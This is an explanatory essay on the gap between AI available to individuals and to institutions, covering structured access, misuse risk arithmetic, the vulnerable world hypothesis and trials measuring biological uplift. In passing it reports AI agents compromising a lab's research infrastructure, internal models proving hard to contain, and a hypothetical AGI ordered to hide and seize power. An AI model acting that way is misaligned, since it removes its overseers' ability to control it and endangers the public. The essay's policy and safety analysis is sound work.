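# Should individuals have weaker AI than governments and companies?

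## What is the gap between personal AI and institutional AI?

At the end of 2026, individuals can use very capable AI, but some companies and governments can use more capable AI. For example, anyone with a paid subscription from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, can use Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Organisations that work on computer security or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra protections against misuse in those fields.

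Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also have unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described these models as far more powerful than the public ones. The sources are anonymous and the public cannot check the comparison, but some of the models' results are public. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes how an unreleased research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. It did make progress on a related problem, raising the share of the relevant points known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Mills reported that by late November an Anthropic mathematician had used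 an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis.

The access gap is the difference between the AI an ordinary person can use and the AI that states, AI companies and selected organisations can use at the same time. Personal AI is any AI a private person can use, whether a company hosts it or it runs on that person's own machine. Institutions are states, companies and other organisations, though many of them have no better access than individuals. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, business and individual plans both include the model, so a dental practice that has never applied for Mythos has the same model as a hobbyist.

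### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model responds usefully. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. They can also change it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing certain requests.

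Developers can let other people use such a file in two ways. They can publish it for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Or they can offer hosted access, keeping the file on servers they control while users send questions and receive answers over the internet. People use Fable, Mythos and ChatGPT through hosted access.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why the choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights matters. Weights are both a tool and information that people can copy and pass on. Hosting gives users the tool without the information needed to rebuild it. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

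Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against harmful use. Some are software, such as a filter that checks the model's answers. Others are procedures, such as vetting customers, limiting how many questions they can ask, and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Shevlane adds controls on modifying and copying the model, because the other safeguards do little if a user can retrain the model to remove them. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic uses filters that divert many questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model, and by default it keeps users' exchanges for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

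Little of this difference in access remains once users can download the model. Researchers have tried to lock models that run on other people's machines, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, but Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle. A developer can therefore reliably give a bank more access than it gives the bank's clerks only while it keeps the weights private. Once the weights are public, the bank and the clerk can use the same model, and they differ only in the hardware they can run it on.

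### Four kinds of access gap

An individual can end up with less than an institution in four quite different ways.

**Models kept inside the laboratory.** In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had a model, called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and work with agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described it as apparently more powerful than the best Mythos model of the time. Anthropic called the improvement noticeable, but smaller than the jump to Mythos a few months before.

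Outsiders can hardly measure the value of a private head start like this. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that the productivity gain had brought some plans forward by six months. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) took this as a sign that the leading laboratories are, for a while, living in the future. Sottiaux was also promoting a model that OpenAI had just put on sale, so his six-month figure calls for some caution.

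Fable 5.2 is the current example of a model released with some abilities blocked. The gap between it and the stronger version, Mythos 5.2, is wide in a few subjects and close to nothing in others, so a virology student will probably notice it while an accountant may never do so. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

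**Models released to institutions first.** Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, to selected partners at the start of April 2026. They included Apple and NVIDIA, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The public got Fable 5 in June, less than three months later according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. The gap then became one of ability instead of time, because Fable 5 came with blocks on hacking and biology while the partners moved on to Mythos 5. Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) described Mythos 5 as another configuration of the same model, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

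**Two people may have the right to use the same model but differ enormously in how much computing power they can afford to run it.** OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile, it was more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Private individuals are free to buy as much, but very few could afford it. Across OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work.

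Shevlane makes a related point about handcuffs. Even if everyone can buy them, the power to make arrests does not spread, because the law lets police officers use them in ways that other people may not. Similarly, an employee cannot turn the firm's surveillance software on the boss. Access to the same tools can leave existing differences in power unchanged or increase them.

Only part of this gap comes from developers restricting access. Nobody forbids a subscriber to spend $7,000 a day. Anthropic told Axios, regarding Model 2, that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, which is different from judging a model too dangerous for the public. Fear of misuse explains only the blocked abilities and the early access for institutions, where a developer gives a finished model to some people and withholds it from others. Even a strong argument from misuse can therefore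 justify only some of the access gap.

Another safety argument for not releasing a model is that it may be hard to control. According to Mills, by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the newest internal models. They were mainly worried that the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, which would be a problem whoever used them.

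### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

Developers were holding models back well before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a text generator, in several sizes and at first shared only the smaller ones, because it expected them to write less convincing fake news articles. This became known as staged release. Shevlane thought the approach was crude, because the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it freely.

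Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose answers were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, and the rest could not get it to produce text. Shevlane argues that withholding information works for facts, such as the number of warheads a country owns, but fails for know-how, because no amount of know-how lets someone do only good things. The developer also cannot take information back after sharing it or stop recipients from passing it on.

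When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let approved users reach the model over the internet. It did this partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use an open version to mass-produce disinformation. It allowed users to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and judged requests to write social media posts case by case. Shevlane named this pattern structured access, meaning a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, designed to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or getting round the controls by modifying or reproducing it. The nearest precedent came from biology, where laboratories that print DNA to order are expected to screen the orders first. Shevlane also suggested that developers might offer different tiers of access to different types of user, which fairly describes Fable and Mythos.

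In late March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of an Anthropic blog post that described a new model, Mythos, as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". According to the draft, Anthropic planned to give organisations early access so they could start repairing their software before a wave of AI-driven attacks arrived. OpenAI had restricted GPT-3 to prevent its misuse, but Anthropic also wanted to give defenders time before attackers obtained other developers' models. Within days, Anthropic released Mythos to partners through a programme named Project Glasswing.

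In *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research in Japan, Tanabe (2026) saw a possible split into two tiers of AI, one for the general public and one with limits on who can use it and for what. Tanabe thought this rational for developers but warned that it could create a gap in competitiveness between those with access to the restricted tier and those without. In Tanabe's account, the outcome depends on how soon models as good as the frontier ones become widespread and how strictly developers and governments control access. Controlled access might work and expand, break up into an unstable two-tier system, or erode until everybody has the strong models in practice. Tanabe placed the world of early June in the first scenario. Fable 5, released that same month with safeguards, also fits that scenario.

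### How capable AI may become, and who may use it

Arguments about powerful AI often conflate the question of how capable anyone should let AI become with the question of who may use a capability that already exists. OpenAI faced the first question in July 2026, when it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause limited OpenAI's own staff as much as anyone else. Anthropic faced the second when it decided to use Model 2 in-house and not release it.

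Mills's sources described debates inside the companies over whether to train new models at all, and whether to keep training them but reserve them for internal use. Halting training would give the public a chance to catch up to the best existing models, while training new models without releasing them would widen the access gap with each one.

Deciding who may use a dangerous AI system doesn't settle whether it should be built. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were behind this year's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

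Whether individuals should have weaker AI than institutions is a version of the second question, because it takes the capability as given and concerns how it is distributed. Shevlane separates two things that people who want "democratic" AI may want. One is for a wide range of people to be able to use it, and the other is for those people to have a collective say in how developers design and deploy it. These can conflict. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can do as they like with their own copy but has no influence over what anybody else does with theirs. Once the weights are released, the public can do very little to enforce limits, even ones it would have voted for.

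## Why might individuals need weaker AI than institutions?

Any group of a billion people probably contains a few who would kill a great many strangers if it were easy. The argument for giving individuals weaker AI starts there. It has four premises:

1. Some capabilities let one person, or a small group, cause mass harm.
2. Among very many users, a few will try.
3. Defence cannot stop every attempt.
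4. Institutions are fewer than individuals, easier to identify and easier to deter.

If all four are true, capabilities of this kind are safer with a limited number of institutions than with everybody. The argument doesn't cover other capabilities, so someone who accepts it can still want the public to have the best available model for tax returns, translation or proving theorems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in January 2026. In the passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, he worried most about biological attacks, which can do enormous damage and are hard to defend against. He described most lone attackers as disturbed people whose behaviour is hard to predict, and thought the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI that made killing easier.

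*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that making AI that can do the work of hackers and virologists widely available would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. It therefore advises states to keep such AI away from those actors while using AI to strengthen their own economies and militaries. Under that policy, states would deliberately maintain the access gap as part of national security.

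### The arithmetic

A simple product gives the expected number of disasters in a year:

expected disasters = users × share who try × chance of success

Suppose 1.2 billion people use a model, one in ten million of them tries to cause a disaster in a given year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. That makes 120 attempts and 1.2 disasters a year. If only 10,000 vetted people can use the model and the rates stay the same, there would be one disaster every 100,000 years.

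The rates are illustrative, and the result moves a long way when they change:

| Users | Share who try in a year | Chance of success | Expected disasters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 12 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 0.012 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.012 |
| 120 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 0.12 |
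| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 0.00001 |

Safeguards that cut an attacker's chance of success from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand prevent as many disasters as taking the model away from 99% of its users. So the arithmetic supports giving the public a model that refuses to help with pathogens as much as it supports denying the public the model altogether.

The chance of success should also include only what the model adds, because some attackers would succeed with just a textbook and a search engine. Researchers have to measure this added chance, called uplift, by experiment.

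Vetting would also change how likely each user is to cause a disaster. It should screen out some dangerous people, but anyone planning an attack has a strong reason to apply or to steal a vetted user's password. Even so, each vetted user would have to be 120,000 times as likely as an ordinary user to cause a disaster before the small group was as dangerous as the large one, and careless vetting alone is unlikely to raise the risk that much.

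### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but turning the idea into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

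Szilard could have tried to keep this secret, but other physicists would have found it sooner or later. The government could have banned physics research, but physics students with nothing to do would have speculated about the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, though some people would have hidden theirs. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed and the state executes people on the spot for owning banned materials.

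Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In this default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

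Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be more than 1,200 people. This figure can't be used directly in the arithmetic above, because it isn't a yearly rate and it concerns people who would use a very easy weapon. But the existence of such people explains why deterrence works badly on individuals. If a technology were destructive enough, the threat of punishment would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

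The more damage a weapon does, the harder it must be to make if civilisation is to survive. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such teams could make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons each, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few more years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. An AI model would be dangerous if it put a pandemic within reach of a patient small group, even if causing one took more than typing a single request.

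Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives might cut this type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. If persuasion reduced the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000, it would prevent devastation only if the number needed were between those two figures. Limiting access to a small vetted group would reduce the number far more. If one person in a million is a willing attacker, a group of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.01. For the worst capabilities, then, a mild restriction may achieve almost nothing while a severe one achieves a great deal.

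Weaker tools for the public are only a small part of what Bostrom discusses. Restricting materials and instruments works against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, like glass and metal. His more general remedy is surveillance that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack, which he illustrates with a compulsory necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. He deliberately says almost nothing about the downsides of such surveillance, and he treats the hypothesis as an open question.

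One of its narrower proposals is to have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy the machine. This resembles hosted access to AI, whereas a model that people have already downloaded is more like the glass.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable, a worry that often accompanies Bostrom's thought experiment. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking. He also cited the lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law. The lack of such a trend doesn't rule out a single invention that changes everything, since that wouldn't show up in the data beforehand. But without a trend, there is little historical evidence for any particular rate one might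 put into the table.

### Harm without malice

Individuals can cause a disaster without wanting one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each person independently estimates whether the step would do good, and acts if they think it would. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic person thinks it would do good, and that person is more likely to be badly wrong in a larger group.

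If each person has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

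In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy livestock farmer, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same. The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to AI. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy was letting a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. A strong AI model could put many more people in that position, for instance by helping an amateur biologist design a genetic change that spreads through a wild species.

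People who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by acting only when a step looks clearly good. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. Setting that threshold requires a fair idea of how many others could act, which one user among a billion hardly has. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, voting, or deferring to existing laws and institutions.

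In principle, even a rule that the tallest person decides would work, because it leaves one decision-maker, however foolish. The curse is therefore a reason to let only a few actors control a dangerous technology, but it gives no special reason to trust institutions with it. If each country defers to its own government, the governments become the group, and the most optimistic one acts for everyone. On the figures above, if four rival laboratories judged independently, there would be an even chance that at least one would go ahead with something harmful.

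Acting without permission has also done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse* discusses this case and responds that the successes of lone dissenters may simply be more memorable than their failures. A later reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends the dissenters. Limits on what individuals can do with AI could obstruct people like Ellsberg as well as people like Austin, unless the limits apply only to a few areas such as pathogens.

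### Can defence keep up?

If defenders could stop every attack, it would hardly matter how many people attacked. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when attackers and defenders both put more resources into a conflict. In its model of hacking, a computer system has a fixed number of flaws. Each side finds some of them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed.

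Say there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the attacker has 9 again, and at 100, none. Equal growth on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can leave no gap in the line.

Better AI for everyone could similarly make software security worse before making it better. Giving defenders better access than attackers would make the bad period less severe. If a program has 100 flaws, and defenders find and fix 90 while attackers independently find 10, the attackers can expect to have only one they can use. Once the attackers can also find 90, they can expect to have nine, the same as when both sides could find only 10, so part of the benefit is temporary.

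The model also assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it, and that nobody writes new software with new flaws. Both assumptions make the model too favorable to defenders. It could also be too unfavorable, because attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defenders.

The good period arrives only if defenders can cover every point of attack and full cover stops the attack there. Missile defence probably fails this test. If one missile in ten gets past the interceptors, then ten missiles produce one hit and a hundred produce ten, even if the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. The defender can't solve this by adding ever more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so more investment on both sides favours the attacker.

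Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to future work, though these are the cases where the argument for limits most needs an answer. Fully defending against a new virus would mean protecting nearly everyone who might catch it, which seems much harder than fixing a program and distributing the fix. The argument for limits is therefore probably stronger for biology than for hacking, and will probably hold for longer.

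### What if the AI always obeys?

Safety researchers worry about AI systems that stop following human instructions. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2024 that obedient AI could be just as deadly once enough people command it. He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and particularly AGI that can improve itself.

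According to this argument, the first AGIs will probably take orders from particular people, because such systems are easier to build than ones with good values of their own, and because the people in charge like having power. Those people could use their early lead to stop anybody else from building AGI. But they may not dare to try, and a weak attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. So more and more people get their own AGI. Each of them has reason to fear the others, and whoever strikes first probably wins. Eventually somebody tells their AGI to hide, build up its strength and take over.

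In a discussion titled *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI*, a commenter proposed a gentler future with about a hundred AGIs. Most governments, some companies and some rich individuals would each have one, while ordinary people would rent limited versions. Any one of the hundred might be able to destroy everything, but the other 99 would prevent it.

Herd thought this arrangement would be too unstable to last more than a few years. Nuclear deterrence has depended on a small number of states, each with cities to lose, and on knowing who fired. A hundred AGI holders would keep inventing new weapons, some of which might let them attack in secret or frame a rival. A handful of systems under a few governments seemed survivable to Herd for a while, though not indefinitely. In a later comment for the White House's science office, which appears in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd expected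 governments to pursue AGI once they saw what it meant for national security, and hoped that the United States might work with China to slow its spread.

Most of the hundred holders in the proposal were governments and companies. If Herd is right, a policy that denies individuals the strongest AI but gives it to every respectable organisation would still end badly.

Several commenters disagreed with Herd's premises. One doubted that attackers have such an advantage in general. This commenter thought biotechnology came closest, but that it was a mistake to assume every other field works the same way. The results for software and ground invasions give this objection some support.

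Another commenter saw a contradiction between two of Herd's assumptions, that early holders of AGI could not stop others from building it and that the first to attack wins. To win, an attacker has to stop the others for good, and if a later attacker could do that, an early holder could have done it too. One reply was that such an attack might be possible but bloody and dangerous, so people would put it off until it was even bloodier. That rescues part of the argument, because an early holder may have a poor chance of stopping everyone while a later one, with better weapons, has a good chance. Herd's argument then requires attack to improve faster than defence over those years, which the first commenter doubted.

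A third suggestion was that the holders would negotiate a merger, because war wastes resources they could divide. Herd answered that a winner who cares mostly about the distant future might prefer a short war that leaves them with nearly all the resources. Nobody in the discussion had a way to settle which is more likely. Herd admitted that some of the scenario was "crazy scifi stuff" and hoped to be wrong.

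### Institutions in the arithmetic

The arithmetic looks so lopsided because of its weakest step, which applies the rates for individuals to 10,000 vetted users and so treats a defence ministry as if it were an individual. That step also counts every disaster equally, whatever its size.

Bostrom's own paper gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. Besides easy weapons for individuals, it describes a second type of vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. The example is a nuclear standoff in which whoever shoots first survives. Fear of the other side's missiles can push ordinary leaders to strike. A handful of leaders with that power would be little worry if only one in a million would ever use it, but under such pressure the share who try could be one in ten.

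Nuclear weapons have been dangerous even though few institutions have held them. No private group is believed to have ever had one. The United States got them first and used them to destroy Japanese cities as soon as they were ready. During the Cold War the world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Institutions can also cause larger accidents than individuals can. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Still, only nine states have nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945, so limiting the number of holders may well have helped.

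Different numbers for institutions can reverse the result. Suppose 100 of them have a dangerous model, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, and half of those attempts succeed because institutions have money, staff and time. That gives an average of one disaster every twenty years. If each does a hundred times the damage of an individual's attack, the average yearly harm equals that of five individual disasters, compared with the 1.2 caused by the 1.2 billion members of the public. These figures are as invented as the earlier ones, but nothing in the case for limits shows that they are less realistic.

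Institutions are easier to identify than individuals, and a company with assets and a licence to lose is easier to deter than someone who expects to die in the attack. A powerful state is harder to deter, because only other powerful states can threaten it, and better policing at home doesn't help when the state itself is the danger. Bostrom suggests that better relations between the few actors involved might help. If rival nuclear powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, even a weapon that gave an advantage to whoever struck first would be much less alarming. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is at least easier than changing those of everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

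Institutions can also do serious harm by using AI to take or keep power, and calculations about disasters don't include this kind of harm. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that societies must design AI from the start so that its power is distributed, because a centralised approach may never lead to a decentralised future.

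## How much does a strong model help one person do serious harm?

AI models can now break into weakly defended computer networks by themselves, and people with little skill have used older models to attack real victims. The evidence that AI helps people do harm with biology is weaker. In the largest laboratory trial, beginners with AI did about as well as those without it, but the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

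### How researchers measure uplift

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift, the extra chance of success that a model gives an attacker. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the model, then compare how many in each group complete the same task.

Researchers can report how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success as a ratio or as a difference, and the expected number of disasters depends on the difference. At the 120 attempts a year used earlier, a model that quadruples the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 adds 0.036 disasters a year. A model that multiplies it by only 1.4, from 5% to 7%, adds 2.4. A larger ratio can therefore add fewer disasters if the attacker had almost no chance without the model.

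Researchers can't ask trial volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute a harmless task, and a student paid by the hour may not work like someone who has been planning an attack for years. Trials are also slow, and developers have usually released better models by the time the results come out.

Testing the model without human participants is much quicker. The model answers exam questions or attempts a task alone, and researchers score the result. This shows what the model can do, but not whether a beginner would ask it the right questions, notice its mistakes or have the manual skill to follow its advice. The score may also be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says the company plans to drop one of its biology tests because it increasingly doubts that high-scoring designs would work in a living cell.

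Developers also ask specialists to work with a model and rate how much it helped. These specialists notice errors that an automatic test would miss, but there are few such specialists, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how well they would have done alone.

Most trials compare the model with the internet. To decide whether individuals should have weaker AI, it is more useful to compare the strong model with the weaker one they would have anyway, because withholding the strong model achieves nothing if the weaker one helps an attacker just as much. Anthropic made this comparison in a virology trial in April. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, participants made an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. So the stronger model probably did help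 more. But participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6, so some of these differences may be noise.

### Beginners in the laboratory

The best evidence on untrained people comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which followed 153 people through eight weeks of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attempted five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type that doctors use in gene therapy. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

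All participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instruction in how to do the tasks. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests). The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

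Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which matters because a real attacker could carry on after eight weeks.

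The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

The result surprised specialists and experienced forecasters, who had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish the core tasks. Because success rates were low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on beginners, but poor evidence against a moderate one. The trial also did not cover buying the materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the separate steps into one project, all of which a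 real attacker would have to do.

### Beginners at the computer

Models from the same period helped beginners far more with written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had studied subjects like English or philosophy and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and typically did one long task each. Participants worked on troubleshooting and planning on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

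People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, beginners with AI scored higher than the experts. The comparison somewhat favored the beginners, who had ample time, while the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners could have gotten more out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

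The laboratory volunteers had to plan their work as well as carry it out, so their results already include any help the models gave with planning, and the benefit was still modest. Most of the advantage that beginners gained on paper seems to have disappeared in the laboratory. For biological weapons, these trials therefore show strong uplift for untrained people in answering questions and planning, but not in producing anything.

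Both trials used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which came out roughly a year before Fable 5. A newer model that gives fewer wrong sequences, or that can identify problems from a photograph of the cells, could remove some of the obstacles that stopped the volunteers. No one knows how much such a model would help a beginner in the laboratory.

### What newer models add for trained biologists

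Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. It does so mainly as a precaution, because it says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model has crossed the lower threshold. Three weeks later, it made the same two judgements about Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, in that model's *System Card* (2026).

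Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a virology test with questions about laboratory images and problems, while experts averaged 22%. Biologists who worked with it were less impressed. They gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers insights that only a few people in the world could give. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, but a third chemist gave it 0, so the evidence on chemical weapons hardly supports any conclusion.

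Reviewers found that the model misjudged scale by a factor of ten or more and gave figures for yields and doses that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch such errors, while others built on them. Amodei thought that unskilled attackers might gain the most from AI. In biology, the evidence so far suggests that skilled attackers gain more, because a model that is often right but sometimes badly wrong is most useful to someone who can recognize its mistakes.

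A strong model may let a trained biologist work well outside their own speciality. In one exercise, Anthropic and a partner gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an AI expert. The teams with plant disease specialists scored only slightly higher than the others, and the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

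Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which one task concerned viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results from the system card. Of the 16 participants, 13 thought they couldn't have finished that task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so although the model saved a great deal of time, the plans probably wouldn't have worked. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that exercises like this would show in advance which model will.

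### Predicting the shell of a virus

One 2026 result looks more alarming. Doctors use adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease, to carry genes into a patient's cells. Researchers try to improve these carriers by changing the virus's protein shell, but many changes stop the shell from forming. Predicting which changes do this would let them run fewer failed experiments.

Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 altered shells with unpublished results, so no model could have learned the answers from the internet. The model estimated the probability that each shell would form. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gets 50%. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models, which it had not specifically trained for this task, scored higher by reasoning alone than protein language models, which are AI systems that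 specialise in protein sequences.

Anthropic published the result partly because the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. A team that can discard bad designs before making them needs fewer attempts, whatever it is trying to make. A general-purpose model that can do this also makes the skill available to people who have never used a specialised protein tool.

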